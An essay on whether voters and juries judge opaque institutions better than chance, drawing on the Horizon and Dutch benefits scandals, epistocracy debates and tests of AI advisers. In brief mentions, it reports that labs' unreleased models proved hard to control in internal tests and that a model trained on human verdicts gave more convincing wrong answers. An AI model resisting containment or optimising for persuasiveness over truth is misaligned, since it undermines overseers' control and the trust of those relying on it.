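Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Outsiders cannot study an unreleased model, so even independent experts know least about the strongest systems. This knowledge gap is between the two companies and everyone else, and it extends to citizens and the state only if governments use such models.

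Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI already helps governments allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies. They also note that it is hard to explain why commonly used "black-box" algorithms acted as they did. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, observes that courts used to receive computer records of what had happened, but now also receive the outputs of models that estimate probabilities.

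Even ordinary software can fail without the officials who use it noticing. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations in August 2025 that staff had covered up a bug in software used by the courts service for England and Wales. The bug made evidence disappear, or seem to have disappeared.

These sources make it plausible that the gap is widening, but none of them measures it over time. Few citizens could follow a tax code or a hospital budget even before AI. But the officials in charge may now be unable to explain a decision when asked. If a citizen doesn't understand a human official's ruling, they can demand reasons for it, and a lawyer or journalist can check whether those reasons are sound.

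### Opacity and misleading evidence

Someone who knows nothing about an institution can only guess whether to keep or change it. Opacity alone therefore leaves voters at chance, and they fall below it when they also have misleading evidence.

Most opaque institutions produce some evidence, because people see how they themselves are treated. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that each citizen votes to keep an institution if their own experience of it has been good and to change it if not. If the institution serves people, 90 percent of citizens have good experiences, and if it has drifted, 80 percent still do. The two cases are equally likely, and citizens' experiences are independent within each case.

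A voter is then right with probability 0.9 if the institution serves people. If it has drifted, only those with a bad experience vote correctly, so a voter is right with probability 0.2. Over both cases, a single voter's chance of being right is

$$\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.2)=0.55$$

A majority does worse than a single voter. With three voters, the majority is right about 53.8 percent of the time, with five about 52.5 percent, and with eleven about 50.6 percent. In a huge electorate, around 90 percent vote to keep a sound institution and around 80 percent to keep one that has drifted, so the majority always keeps the institution and is right only half the time.

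More generally, let $g_S$ be the probability of a good experience if the institution serves people and $g_D$ the probability if it has drifted. With even odds, a single voter is right with probability

$$p=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(g_S-g_D)$$

The same formula applies to a judge who relies on slang to tell a person from a chatbot, and it gives competence averaged over both cases. The majority verdict of a huge electorate depends instead on whether $g_S$ and $g_D$ are each above or below one half, because the majority keeps any institution that treats most people well.

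| Good experiences if it serves people | Good experiences if it has drifted | One voter right | What a huge majority does | Huge majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 85% | Keeps the sound institution and changes the drifted one | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 55% | Keeps both | 50% |
| 85% | 85% | 50% | Keeps both | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 45% | Keeps both | 50% |
| 45% | 60% | 42.5% | Changes the sound institution and keeps the drifted one | 0% |

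In the third row, good experiences are equally common whether or not the institution has drifted. About 85 percent of people vote to keep it in either case, so the votes carry no information about drift. In the second row, support is ten points lower after drift, so the votes do carry information. A simple majority rule gives the same result in both cases, but a stricter requirement for keeping the institution could give different results.

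Average competence falls below one half only if a drifted institution gives people better experiences than a sound one. That could happen if a sound institution makes people noticeably worse off now so that they benefit later, as when a government spends money on flood defences instead of relief payments. It could also happen if a drifted institution puts its effort into whatever citizens notice. An agency that used AI to raise its satisfaction scores would be selecting for approval. Wen and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model on people's verdicts, and its wrong answers became more convincing.

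Voters whose average competence is above one half can still do badly when their vote is most needed. In the second row, their competence is 0.55 overall but only 0.2 when the institution has drifted. In the terms of Dietrich and Spiekermann's competence-sensitive theorem, voters face a misleading question when a drifted institution still treats most people well. The good service misleads them, and opacity prevents them from finding out that the service is a poor guide. After a good experience, a voter who knew the figures would be only 53 percent sure that the institution was sound.

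Assuming that only half of institutions serve people is also pessimistic. If nine in ten do, an electorate that keeps all of them is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a single voter. But if institutions gradually got worse and that share fell to 50 percent, the majority's accuracy would fall to 50 percent too. The average share of votes to keep an institution would only fall from 89 to 85 percent, so the results would give people little cause for alarm.

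Harm that falls on a few people is even harder for a majority to detect. If drift reduces the share of good experiences from 90 to 89 percent, a single voter is right 50.5 percent of the time overall, but almost nine in ten voters are wrong about the drifted institution. The British Post Office failed its own branch managers in roughly this way.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was an accounting program, not AI. According to NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, the technology company Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, used it to record sales, payments and cash. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office held the sub-postmasters personally liable for the shortfalls.

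One Horizon fault is named after the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, where the screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. She pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Sub-postmasters with an unexplained shortfall could pay it themselves or dispute it through a helpline. Some instead declared that the accounts balanced so that they could open the next day, and the Post Office then accused them of false accounting.

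The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number at over 900. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, as English law allows. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support.

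Most of the public had no reason to suspect any of this. Customers bought stamps and collected pensions as usual, and they saw almost nothing of how the Post Office treated the person behind the counter. Britain held six general elections between Horizon's arrival and the High Court's ruling against it in December 2019, and Horizon was not a national issue in any of them. If anyone had asked voters whether the Post Office needed to change because of its accounting software, their own experience would have suggested that it did not.

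### The presumption that computers work

Jurors faced the problem more directly, because they had to decide whether a particular sub-postmaster was guilty. Before Horizon, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement with section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. An amendment to the *Victims and Courts Bill* proposed to restore the rule.

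After the repeal, courts applied an older presumption from the common law. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to EWI, an institute for expert witnesses, if the defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the other side has to prove that it was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have evidence of a fault without access to the system. Sub-postmasters had to show signs of a fault in a program whose inner workings and error records only Fujitsu and the Post Office could examine.

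The presumption that Horizon worked correctly gave jurors grounds to treat the shortfall as real, and a real shortfall suggested theft. Without that presumption, jurors who did not know whether Horizon was reliable should have acquitted, because guilt had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

Another hypothetical example shows how far this could lower jurors' competence. Suppose that 10,000 sub-postmasters use the program and 20 of them steal. All 20 thefts produce a shortfall, but faults create a false one at 1 percent of the honest branches, or about 100. Prosecutors charge all of the roughly 120 sub-postmasters whose branches show a shortfall. About 100 of these defendants are innocent, so a juror who treats a shortfall as proof of theft is right only about 17 percent of the time. Adding jurors would not help, because they would all rely on the same assumption.

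The error is easy to make because a program that is right about 99 percent of honest branches sounds reliable. Jurors needed to know how many false shortfalls there were for each theft. The Post Office had reports of faults from many branches but did not tell them. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Many other defendants never faced a jury because they pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge or prison.

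Sub-postmasters have also testified that helpline staff told them nobody else was having trouble. This misleading evidence was especially damaging because news of similar shortfalls elsewhere would have been the best sign that the software was at fault.

### What exposed the error

The people who had suffered from Horizon's faults did most to expose them. In 2009 *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch after disputing shortfalls, helped to found a campaign group. Eventually 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. The case gave their experts access to Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish,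 a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money on its defence.

Public anger came four years after the judge's ruling. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, recalls how angry people were in January 2024, after ITV broadcast a drama about the case. Within five months, Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. The public had not found the error, but their reaction sped up the remedy once they understood what had happened to the victims. Viewers could follow a story about people wrongly accused of stealing without knowing how the software worked.

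The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report, on the harm to victims and their compensation, in July 2025. According to the Independent, the inquiry concluded that senior people at the Post Office should have known that the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He also criticised the Post Office and the government for being unnecessarily adversarial over compensation. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) asked the government and, where appropriate, the Post Office and Fujitsu to respond to the recommendations by 10 October 2025.

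Five more volumes will trace events from Horizon's beginnings to 2026. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that they were still some months from completion and that he had begun sending warning letters to people he intended to criticise. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that police will wait for the final report before recommending charges. By the end of November 2026, the police investigation had focused on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected by NewsNow. More than 25 years after Horizon was first installed, there is still no official finding on who knew about its faults and when.

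The law on computer evidence has also been slow to change. The Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption that computers are reliable from January to April 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing it with a rule that courts could admit disputed computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the proposal after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who also supported it, said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through court rules instead, and complained that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. According to the minister's own letter, which Parallel Parliament records him reading out, parties in France who rely on digital evidence must show that it is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany a system must pass formal tests before a court can rely on its output.

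The exposure of Horizon did not end all similar disputes. Capture, the accounting program that some Post Office branches used before Horizon, also had faults. The government has agreed to compensate people harmed by Capture, but Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a conviction linked to the program.

### What Dutch voters knew

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, voters learned about the failure before they went to the polls. During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused well over 20,000 parents of benefit fraud. It often demanded that they repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing document or a small mistake. Officials used a self-learning risk model to help choose which applications to examine, and nationality was one of its indicators. The Dutch Data Protection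 Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

The opaque risk model was only part of the problem, because the practice of demanding full repayment also did harm. Lawyers could read the rules behind that practice and the judgments that applied them, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. An institution can do great harm through public rules, so making AI systems easier to inspect would not be a complete remedy.

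Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pursued the story with two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. A parliamentary committee published a report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the election followed in March.

Rutte's party came first again and rose from 33 seats to 34. The four parties of the coalition that had resigned rose from 76 seats to 78 and formed the next government. Leijten's Socialist Party fell from 14 seats to nine. Omtzigt's Christian Democrats, who belonged to the coalition, fell from 19 to 15, although he personally received more than 340,000 votes.

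The election result doesn't show that Dutch voters were below chance. They were choosing a parliament during a pandemic, not voting on the tax authority. The government had already resigned and promised compensation. Switching parties was also not an obvious way to change the tax authority, since several large parties had supported harsh measures against benefit fraud and the Labour Party had governed with Rutte until 2017. A voter could condemn the scandal and still have good reasons to support a coalition party.

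The Dutch election shows that voters can know about a failure without it deciding their vote. The wrongly accused parents made up well under 1 percent of about 13 million eligible voters, and everyone else had to weigh other people's suffering against many other concerns. Better public understanding would have addressed the problem in Britain, where most voters did not know that anything was wrong, but not in the Netherlands, where voters knew but could not vote on the issue separately.

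### Detecting failure without a majority

Both scandals also support a more hopeful view, because neither was exposed by a majority's judgement. Victims complained, reporters and politicians took up their cases, and investigators obtained documents. Most citizens didn't need to understand Horizon's code or the Dutch risk model. If victims, reporters, politicians and investigators can still do this when AI runs the institutions, voters may not need to detect drift themselves.

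These methods have a mathematical advantage over voting. A majority vote registers a failure only if more than half of the voters recognise it, whereas a single proven case can be enough to start an investigation. Suppose that an institution harms $m$ people and each of them independently has a probability $q$ of proving what happened. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

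If 1,000 victims each have a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, at least one almost certainly will. Even if each has a one in a thousand chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. Having more victims makes a success more likely, even though each of them is very likely to fail. Meanwhile, a majority made up of millions of satisfied customers would go on voting to keep the institution.

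Horizon took much longer to expose than this formula might suggest, because the victims' chances of success were not independent. They all faced the same legal presumption, the same misleading helpline and the same refusal to disclose faults. Additional victims make exposure less likely to fail, but a shared obstacle weakens that effect, just as a shared source of error weakens the effect of adding voters. The formula also leaves out false complaints. People make those about sound institutions too, so somebody has to be able to tell a proven case from a mistaken one.

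Personal harm alerts people to an institution's failures only if the victims notice it. A sub-postmaster who receives a demand for £24,000 knows that something is wrong. If an automated tax office overcharged everyone by £20 a year, few people would notice and hardly anyone would sue. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might have no individual victims. In the Horizon case, courts and journalists were also independent of the Post Office. Judges, reporters and auditors would be less independent if they relied on the same few AI models as the institutions they scrutinise, since a flaw in one model could then affect both a decision and its review.

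Investigators with access to an AI system may still be unable to explain its output. Once Fujitsu's records were available, experts could trace a shortfall to a particular fault, but a model that has learned from millions of examples may contain no comparable faulty instruction. Baroness Kidron asked in the March 2026 debate how a person could contest such evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Parallel Parliament also records Baroness Hamwee imagining how it would feel to go to prison on evidence that nobody could explain.

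Investigators can test an AI system in ways they couldn't test a human official. They can submit the same benefit application a thousand times, change only the applicant's nationality, and count how often the decision changes. An official would soon notice the repetition, and might not admit to any prejudice. Such a test can reveal discrimination even when nobody can explain how the model reached its decisions. But the investigators need access to the system and a standard for what it should have decided.

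## What would help if majorities were below the threshold

If citizens were below chance on an important question, encouraging more of them to vote would do harm, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the electorate grows. Higher turnout helps only if the new voters are better judges than the existing ones. If 60 percent of citizens vote, with an average competence of 0.49, and everyone else joins them, the new voters would need an average above 0.515 to raise the average of the whole electorate above 0.5. If the original voters averaged 0.45, the new voters would need an average above 0.575.

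When voters are below chance, a smaller electorate is wrong less often, but even one such voter deciding alone does worse than a coin flip. Reversing the majority's choices would work better, but someone would have to know which ones to reverse, and a government that claimed to know could overrule any vote it disliked.

### Changing the vote needed

A milder reform changes the share of votes that a decision needs. In the earlier illustration, 90 percent of citizens vote to keep an institution that serves them and 80 percent vote to keep one that has drifted, so a simple majority keeps both. Requiring 85 percent to keep an institution would preserve the sound one and remove the drifted one. A vote of 1,001 people is enough for this rule to give the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time, because chance rarely shifts the result of a vote that size by five points.

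The cut-off works only if whoever sets it knows the rates at which sound and drifted institutions satisfy people. If sound institutions satisfied 84 percent of people and drifted ones 74 percent, an 85 percent rule would reject both. If drifted ones satisfied 87 percent, it would keep both. Either way it would be right half the time, like the simple majority it replaced. To learn the rates, officials would need the answer key that Estlund said nobody has. An agency that knew it needed 85 percent approval would also have a reason to work on its approval, which could lift a drifted agency above the cut-off.

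Most supermajority rules in real constitutions have the opposite effect, since they make change harder. In the illustration, only 20 percent of people vote to change a drifted institution, so requiring two thirds for change would make it even harder to correct than a simple majority does.

Changing the share of the vote an option needs can correct for a lean towards one option, but it cannot help when voters are below chance whichever option is correct. At a competence of 0.40, an option gets 40 percent of the vote when it is right and 60 percent when it is wrong. A cut-off below 40 percent therefore always adopts the option, one above 60 percent never does, and one in between adopts it only when it is wrong.

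Condorcet also wanted more than a bare majority for some decisions, such as criminal convictions, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. But his reasoning assumed competent judges. When voters are right less than half the time, a bigger lead makes the winner more likely to be wrong.

### Giving more power to the competent

Epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge or competence, is most promising when average competence is low but some people judge well. Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, simulated voters at five levels of competence, from about 0.12 to 0.86, with an average of 0.49. They compared ordinary majority rule with several rules that use these differences in competence. In one of these, each person is good at some of five questions and bad at others, and has five votes to spread over them.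 The table gives the probability of a correct decision on one question.

| Rule | 15 voters | 105 voters | 1,005 voters | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.23 | Nothing |
| Only the best fifth vote | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Who the best judges are |
| Votes weighted by competence | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | How competent each voter is, as a number |
| Five votes each, spread as the voter likes | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Which questions one judges best oneself |

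The gains depend entirely on differences in competence between voters. If every voter had a competence of 0.49, there would be no experts to pick. If a shared prejudice put even the best fifth below one half, a majority vote among them would also be more likely to be wrong than right.

The last rule looks the most attractive, since everybody has the same number of votes and nobody has to rate anybody else's competence. In the simulation, people knew their own strengths. They put three votes on the question they were best at judging, two on their second best and none on the others, so the average vote had a competence of 0.79. Bradley and Thompson think that people can usually rank their strengths, but concede that the rule does worse than majority rule when they cannot. Koriat's experiments suggest that this would happen on misleading questions, where people who give the popular wrong answer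 are more confident than the rest. Voters who mistook their two worst questions for their two best would cast votes with an average competence of 0.19.

Jason Brennan makes more direct proposals, one of which is to restrict the vote to people who pass a competence test. In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick quote his argument that universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing every jury verdict, even when we know the jurors were incompetent. He thinks restricted suffrage is unjust too, but only about as unjust as a minimum voting age, which also draws a line that people can reasonably dispute.

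In another of his proposals, "government by simulated oracle", everyone votes, takes a test of political knowledge and supplies demographic details. Officials then decide the election by estimating how the same population would have voted if everyone had been fully informed. Caplan constructed his "enlightened public" similarly, and Friedman's objection applies here too, since people who score well may agree only because they were taught the same things.

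Mulligan rejects voter exams because nobody knows what to put on one. Knowing how a bill becomes law may not help anyone judge a policy, and he asks how an examiner should treat a person with doctoral-level knowledge of economics who cannot find Iraq on a map. Exams would also discourage people from voting, and his own method, which estimates competence from voting records, becomes more accurate with more voters. So he would keep universal suffrage and weight votes by estimated competence.

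Even if the estimates were right, Mulligan's scheme would require the state to store how each person voted in every election, which means giving up a fully secret ballot. Mulligan would also keep the voting weights secret, perhaps as classified information, so that no citizen could use a high weight to claim superiority over another. But then citizens couldn't check their own weights, and the election itself would become opaque. He says he has "no idea" whether the system would produce better results than democracy does, and thinks only trial and error could settle it.

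### Who would accept the test

David Estlund grants that education probably improves political judgement but denies that this entitles the educated to more power. He holds that a form of government must be justifiable to every reasonable citizen, and he thinks reasonable citizens could reject any proposed test of competence. The people who pass may share other traits, such as the biases of their race or class, that cancel out the benefit of their knowledge.

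Suppose that half of citizens pass a test, and that on a question about how officials treat the poor, those who pass have a competence of 0.48, while those who fail, many of whom are poor, have a competence of 0.56. The full electorate averages 0.52, so its majority would almost always be right. If only those who passed could vote, the majority would almost always be wrong, even if these voters were better judges of nearly everything else.

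In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan recounts Estlund's view that a citizen may reasonably suspect such a bias without proof, even if nobody can measure or name it, given the record of regimes that privileged some citizens over others. Mulligan replies that a standard this low would rule out democracy too. A reasonable citizen could believe that the ordinary electorate's biases cancel the benefits of its size, and would have better evidence for this than for the bias Estlund describes, including Caplan's surveys and the studies that found racism reduced Barack Obama's vote in 2008. Mulligan argues that an objection to one form of government cannot be sound if it defeats every plausible form.

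Estlund had tried to preempt this by arguing that unequal voting needs more justification than majority rule. Under majority rule anyone may be outvoted on a given day, but unequal voting formally and permanently subjects some people to the rule of others. Mulligan replies that if coercion is what needs justifying, the natural default is no government, not democracy.

Mulligan seems right about bias, since a competence of 0.49 is as conceivable for a whole electorate as for its educated half. He is less convincing about the extra burden. Unlike equal voting, an epistocracy needs an official ranking of citizens, and whoever controls the ranking can shut out the people who would vote to change it. Brennan himself has warned that a competence exam would be "ripe for abuse and institutional capture".

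### Elected representatives

Landa and Pevnick, political scientists at New York University, argue that a well-designed representative democracy already delivers what epistocrats want, without a competence test. A legislator's vote is far more likely than a citizen's to decide an issue, so a legislator has more reason to study it. In Caplan's account, voters risk little by holding comforting false beliefs because their votes almost never matter, but this is less true in a chamber of a few hundred. The prospect of re-election also gives legislators a reason to use what they learn for the voters' benefit. Since these incentives would improve almost anyone who held the office, citizens need not agree beforehand on who is superior. If those in office turn out to share a harmful bias, voters can replace them, which is Landa and Pevnick's answer to Estlund.

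Representation also limits the harm a reversal can do. Suppose voters have a competence of 0.45 both on policies and in choosing between two candidates, one of whom would get 70 percent of policies right and the other 60 percent. The country would almost always choose wrongly if it voted on each policy directly. If it elected a candidate instead, it would almost always elect the worse one but still get 60 percent of policies right. This protection disappears if both candidates win votes by promising the policies that voters mistakenly favor, as Caplan expects them to.

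Landa and Pevnick also think voters are more competent under representation, because they have to judge results, which is easier than judging policies. Anyone can notice that the economy is doing badly, while few people know what would fix it. They suggest that voters who see only results may even do better than voters who also follow policy debates but misunderstand them, because politicians will pander to those misunderstandings.

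That argument is strongest where results arrive before the next election and reflect what the government did. It is weak for flood defences, whose benefits may not be visible for decades, and for institutions that please most people but fail some. Landa and Pevnick expect voters to police only "salient policy outcomes", and they present their account as an aim for well-designed systems, not a description of existing ones.

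### Choosing advisers

Voters who doubt their own judgement can follow someone else's. Suppose everyone votes as one of two advisers recommends, and one adviser is right 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The majority always sides with the more popular adviser, so it is right 80 percent of the time if 55 percent of voters pick the better one, but only 40 percent of the time if 45 percent do.

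Delegation can therefore help people who are below chance on a policy, if they choose the right person to trust more than half the time. Bradley and Thompson similarly argue that electing experts helps if people judge competence better than they judge the question itself. They also see a regress, because some people will be better than others at recognising experts, so the argument for giving experts more say applies again to the choice of experts, and then to the choice of those who choose them.

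A track record can stop the regress. People trust weather forecasters without understanding meteorology because they find out the next day whether it rained. They may wait thirty years to see the effects of a pension reform, and then disagree about what the reform caused.

The adviser may also be a machine. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher models his argument on Estlund's case against rule by experts. He argues that when officials hand public decisions to an algorithm, it might find better answers than people do and still lack legitimate authority, because citizens must be able to take part in public decisions and understand them. People could resist by limiting the use of algorithms, or accommodate them by using technology to improve their own understanding. Danaher doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing other things we value in public decision-making.

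Danaher writes about legitimacy, but the loss of understanding also threatens accuracy. Citizens who hand a decision to a reliable system they cannot follow have no obvious way to notice when it stops being reliable.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton 2026) tested how good AI advisers might be on a task without a checkable answer, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test kept the 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with the first group's preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and almost all the models were statistically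 close to chance.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, matching the researchers on 69 percent of them. Together, the two figures suggest that it matched the researchers on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its prompt when both proposals answer the same one. If so, how well a proposal answers its prompt is another plausible cue that misleads.

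When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. The low score may have been bad luck, since a model guessing at random on 92 pairs would score under 45 percent about one time in six. But the rerun shows that a newer and more capable model is not necessarily a better adviser on such questions.

The answer key may also contain errors. Discussion and keeping only the confident judgements raised agreement among the researchers from 53 to 68 percent. In Koriat's experiments, discussion also made people more confident on the questions they got wrong, so agreement among experts may partly reflect shared errors. A commenter on LessWrong's page for *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

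AI does far better at research when the results can be scored. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models and human experts design series of experiments for eight AI research problems, while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human attempts and used its computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. An AI adviser can therefore earn an excellent record on verifiable questions and still give voters poor advice on political ones, where nobody can check it.

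### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes confirm that a result is right without following how anyone reached it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have read it, but Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*), which is still far too long for most mathematicians to read.

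The check works because Lean breaks a proof down into small steps, and a fairly short program tests each step against fixed rules of logic. People still have to make sure that the checking program is sound, and read the statement at the top to confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. Both tasks are much smaller than reading the proof, and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check. No vote among mathematicians is needed, so it does not matter whether most would have judged the argument correctly.

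An institution can offer something similar when its task is precisely defined. If the law sets a benefit by formula, an auditor can recalculate the payment without knowing how the agency's software works. The auditor doesn't need to check every case. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, whether the agency makes ten thousand decisions a year or ten million. An auditor who recognises only half of the errors needs a sample of about 600 to have the same chance of finding one. Unlike complaints, a random sample can also catch mistakes that victims haven't noticed.

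Of the two scandals described earlier, one involved a verifiable task and the other an open-ended one. Horizon's accounts were supposed to match the transactions that sub-postmasters had made, and an outsider with access to the records could test whether they did. The Dutch courts backed the demands for full repayment for years, so an audit of whether officials applied the rules would have approved many of those demands. There was no formula for checking whether the rules themselves served citizens.

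Audits also depend on access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how outside testers found a weak safeguard in an early version of the model, which OpenAI then corrected. The testers could find it only because OpenAI had given them access before release. Public disclosure avoids that dependence, but most people won't read technical records, so they will again have to choose whose reading to trust.

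An audit can help even if only some voters trust it. In the illustration with 90 and 80 percent approval, suppose that 40 percent of voters follow a published audit while the rest go by experience. If the audit correctly reports drift, 52 percent vote for change. If it wrongly reports drift in a sound institution, only 46 percent do, so the institution is left as it is. This works only in a narrow range, because a correct report doesn't win a majority if fewer than 37.5 percent of voters follow the audit, and a false report does win one if more than about 44 percent follow it.

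### Education and easier questions

Condorcet thought a large assembly could safely decide matters of security, liberty and property, where he expected each person to learn enough from having a direct interest.

Condorcet also wanted to raise voters' competence. In April 1792 he presented a plan for free public education to France's Legislative Assembly. He wanted teaching to be as independent of political authority as possible, and he opposed teaching even the constitution or the Declaration of Rights as articles of faith. This fits his diagnosis of prejudice, because a below-chance electorate needs above all to lose its false beliefs, and a school system that taught everyone the same false doctrine would make majorities even more likely to be wrong.

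Time for learning is limited, however, and Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, ask whether a fixed amount of study time raises majority accuracy more when it is spent on a few people or on many. In their basic model, everyone starts at a competence of one half and improves steadily with study. If people learn at the same rate in groups of any size, dividing the time among more of them lowers majority accuracy, unless there is enough time for everyone to master the subject. When study time is short, a larger group does better only if its members learn faster together than one person would alone. Members of a group of seven must learn more than three times as fast, and members of a large group of $n$ people about $\sqrt{n\pi/2}$ times as fast, which for 10,001 people is about 125 times.

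Adding voters becomes useful again if study can raise competence only to a certain limit. If that limit is two thirds, a majority vote of three fully trained people is right 74 percent of the time, and a larger trained group does better.

Arrhenius and Markström don't consider voters who start below one half, for whom spreading study time thinly is worse. Suppose people start with a 0.40 chance of being right, gain one percentage point per hour of study up to a maximum of 0.60, and have 220 hours to share. Eleven people with 20 hours each reach 0.60, and their majority is right about 75 percent of the time. In a group of 101, each person gets about two hours and reaches only 0.42, and the majority is right about 6 percent of the time. This is a reason to prefer the small assemblies chosen by lot that Landemore recommends to a campaign that tells every voter a little, provided the assemblies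 have time to learn.

Faster learning by the most competent members doesn't always help the others. In one of Arrhenius and Markström's simulations of four people, each drifts towards the average competence of those close to their own level, except for one who keeps improving independently. That person gradually raises the others' competence. When the same person learns twice as fast, they get too far ahead to influence the others, whose competence settles just above one half.

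Dividing a question into parts can also make it easier. Bradley and Thompson consider a conclusion that holds only if five claims are all true. Suppose they are all true, and each voter has a 0.51 chance of accepting each one. A voter who accepts the conclusion only if they accept all five claims will accept it about 3 percent of the time, so a large majority will reject it. If 10,005 people vote on each claim separately, the probability that majorities accept all five is 0.89. Voters must still be above the threshold on the parts. If their chance of accepting each claim is 0.49, the probability that majorities accept all five is less than one in a hundred million.

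Political questions are often hard to handle this way. Landa and Pevnick object to giving each policy area its own citizens' assembly, because people who have studied only health care cannot judge whether a new treatment programme is worth the schools or roads it would displace. The same groups might also lose out in one area after another, with no one responsible for noticing.

Landa and Pevnick have a similar doubt about letting citizens choose the goals and leaving the methods to officials. Suppose voters ask for smaller wealth gaps between racial groups, and a government narrows them a little and reports that it could do no more. To check this claim, voters would need much of the expertise that the division of labour was supposed to spare them.
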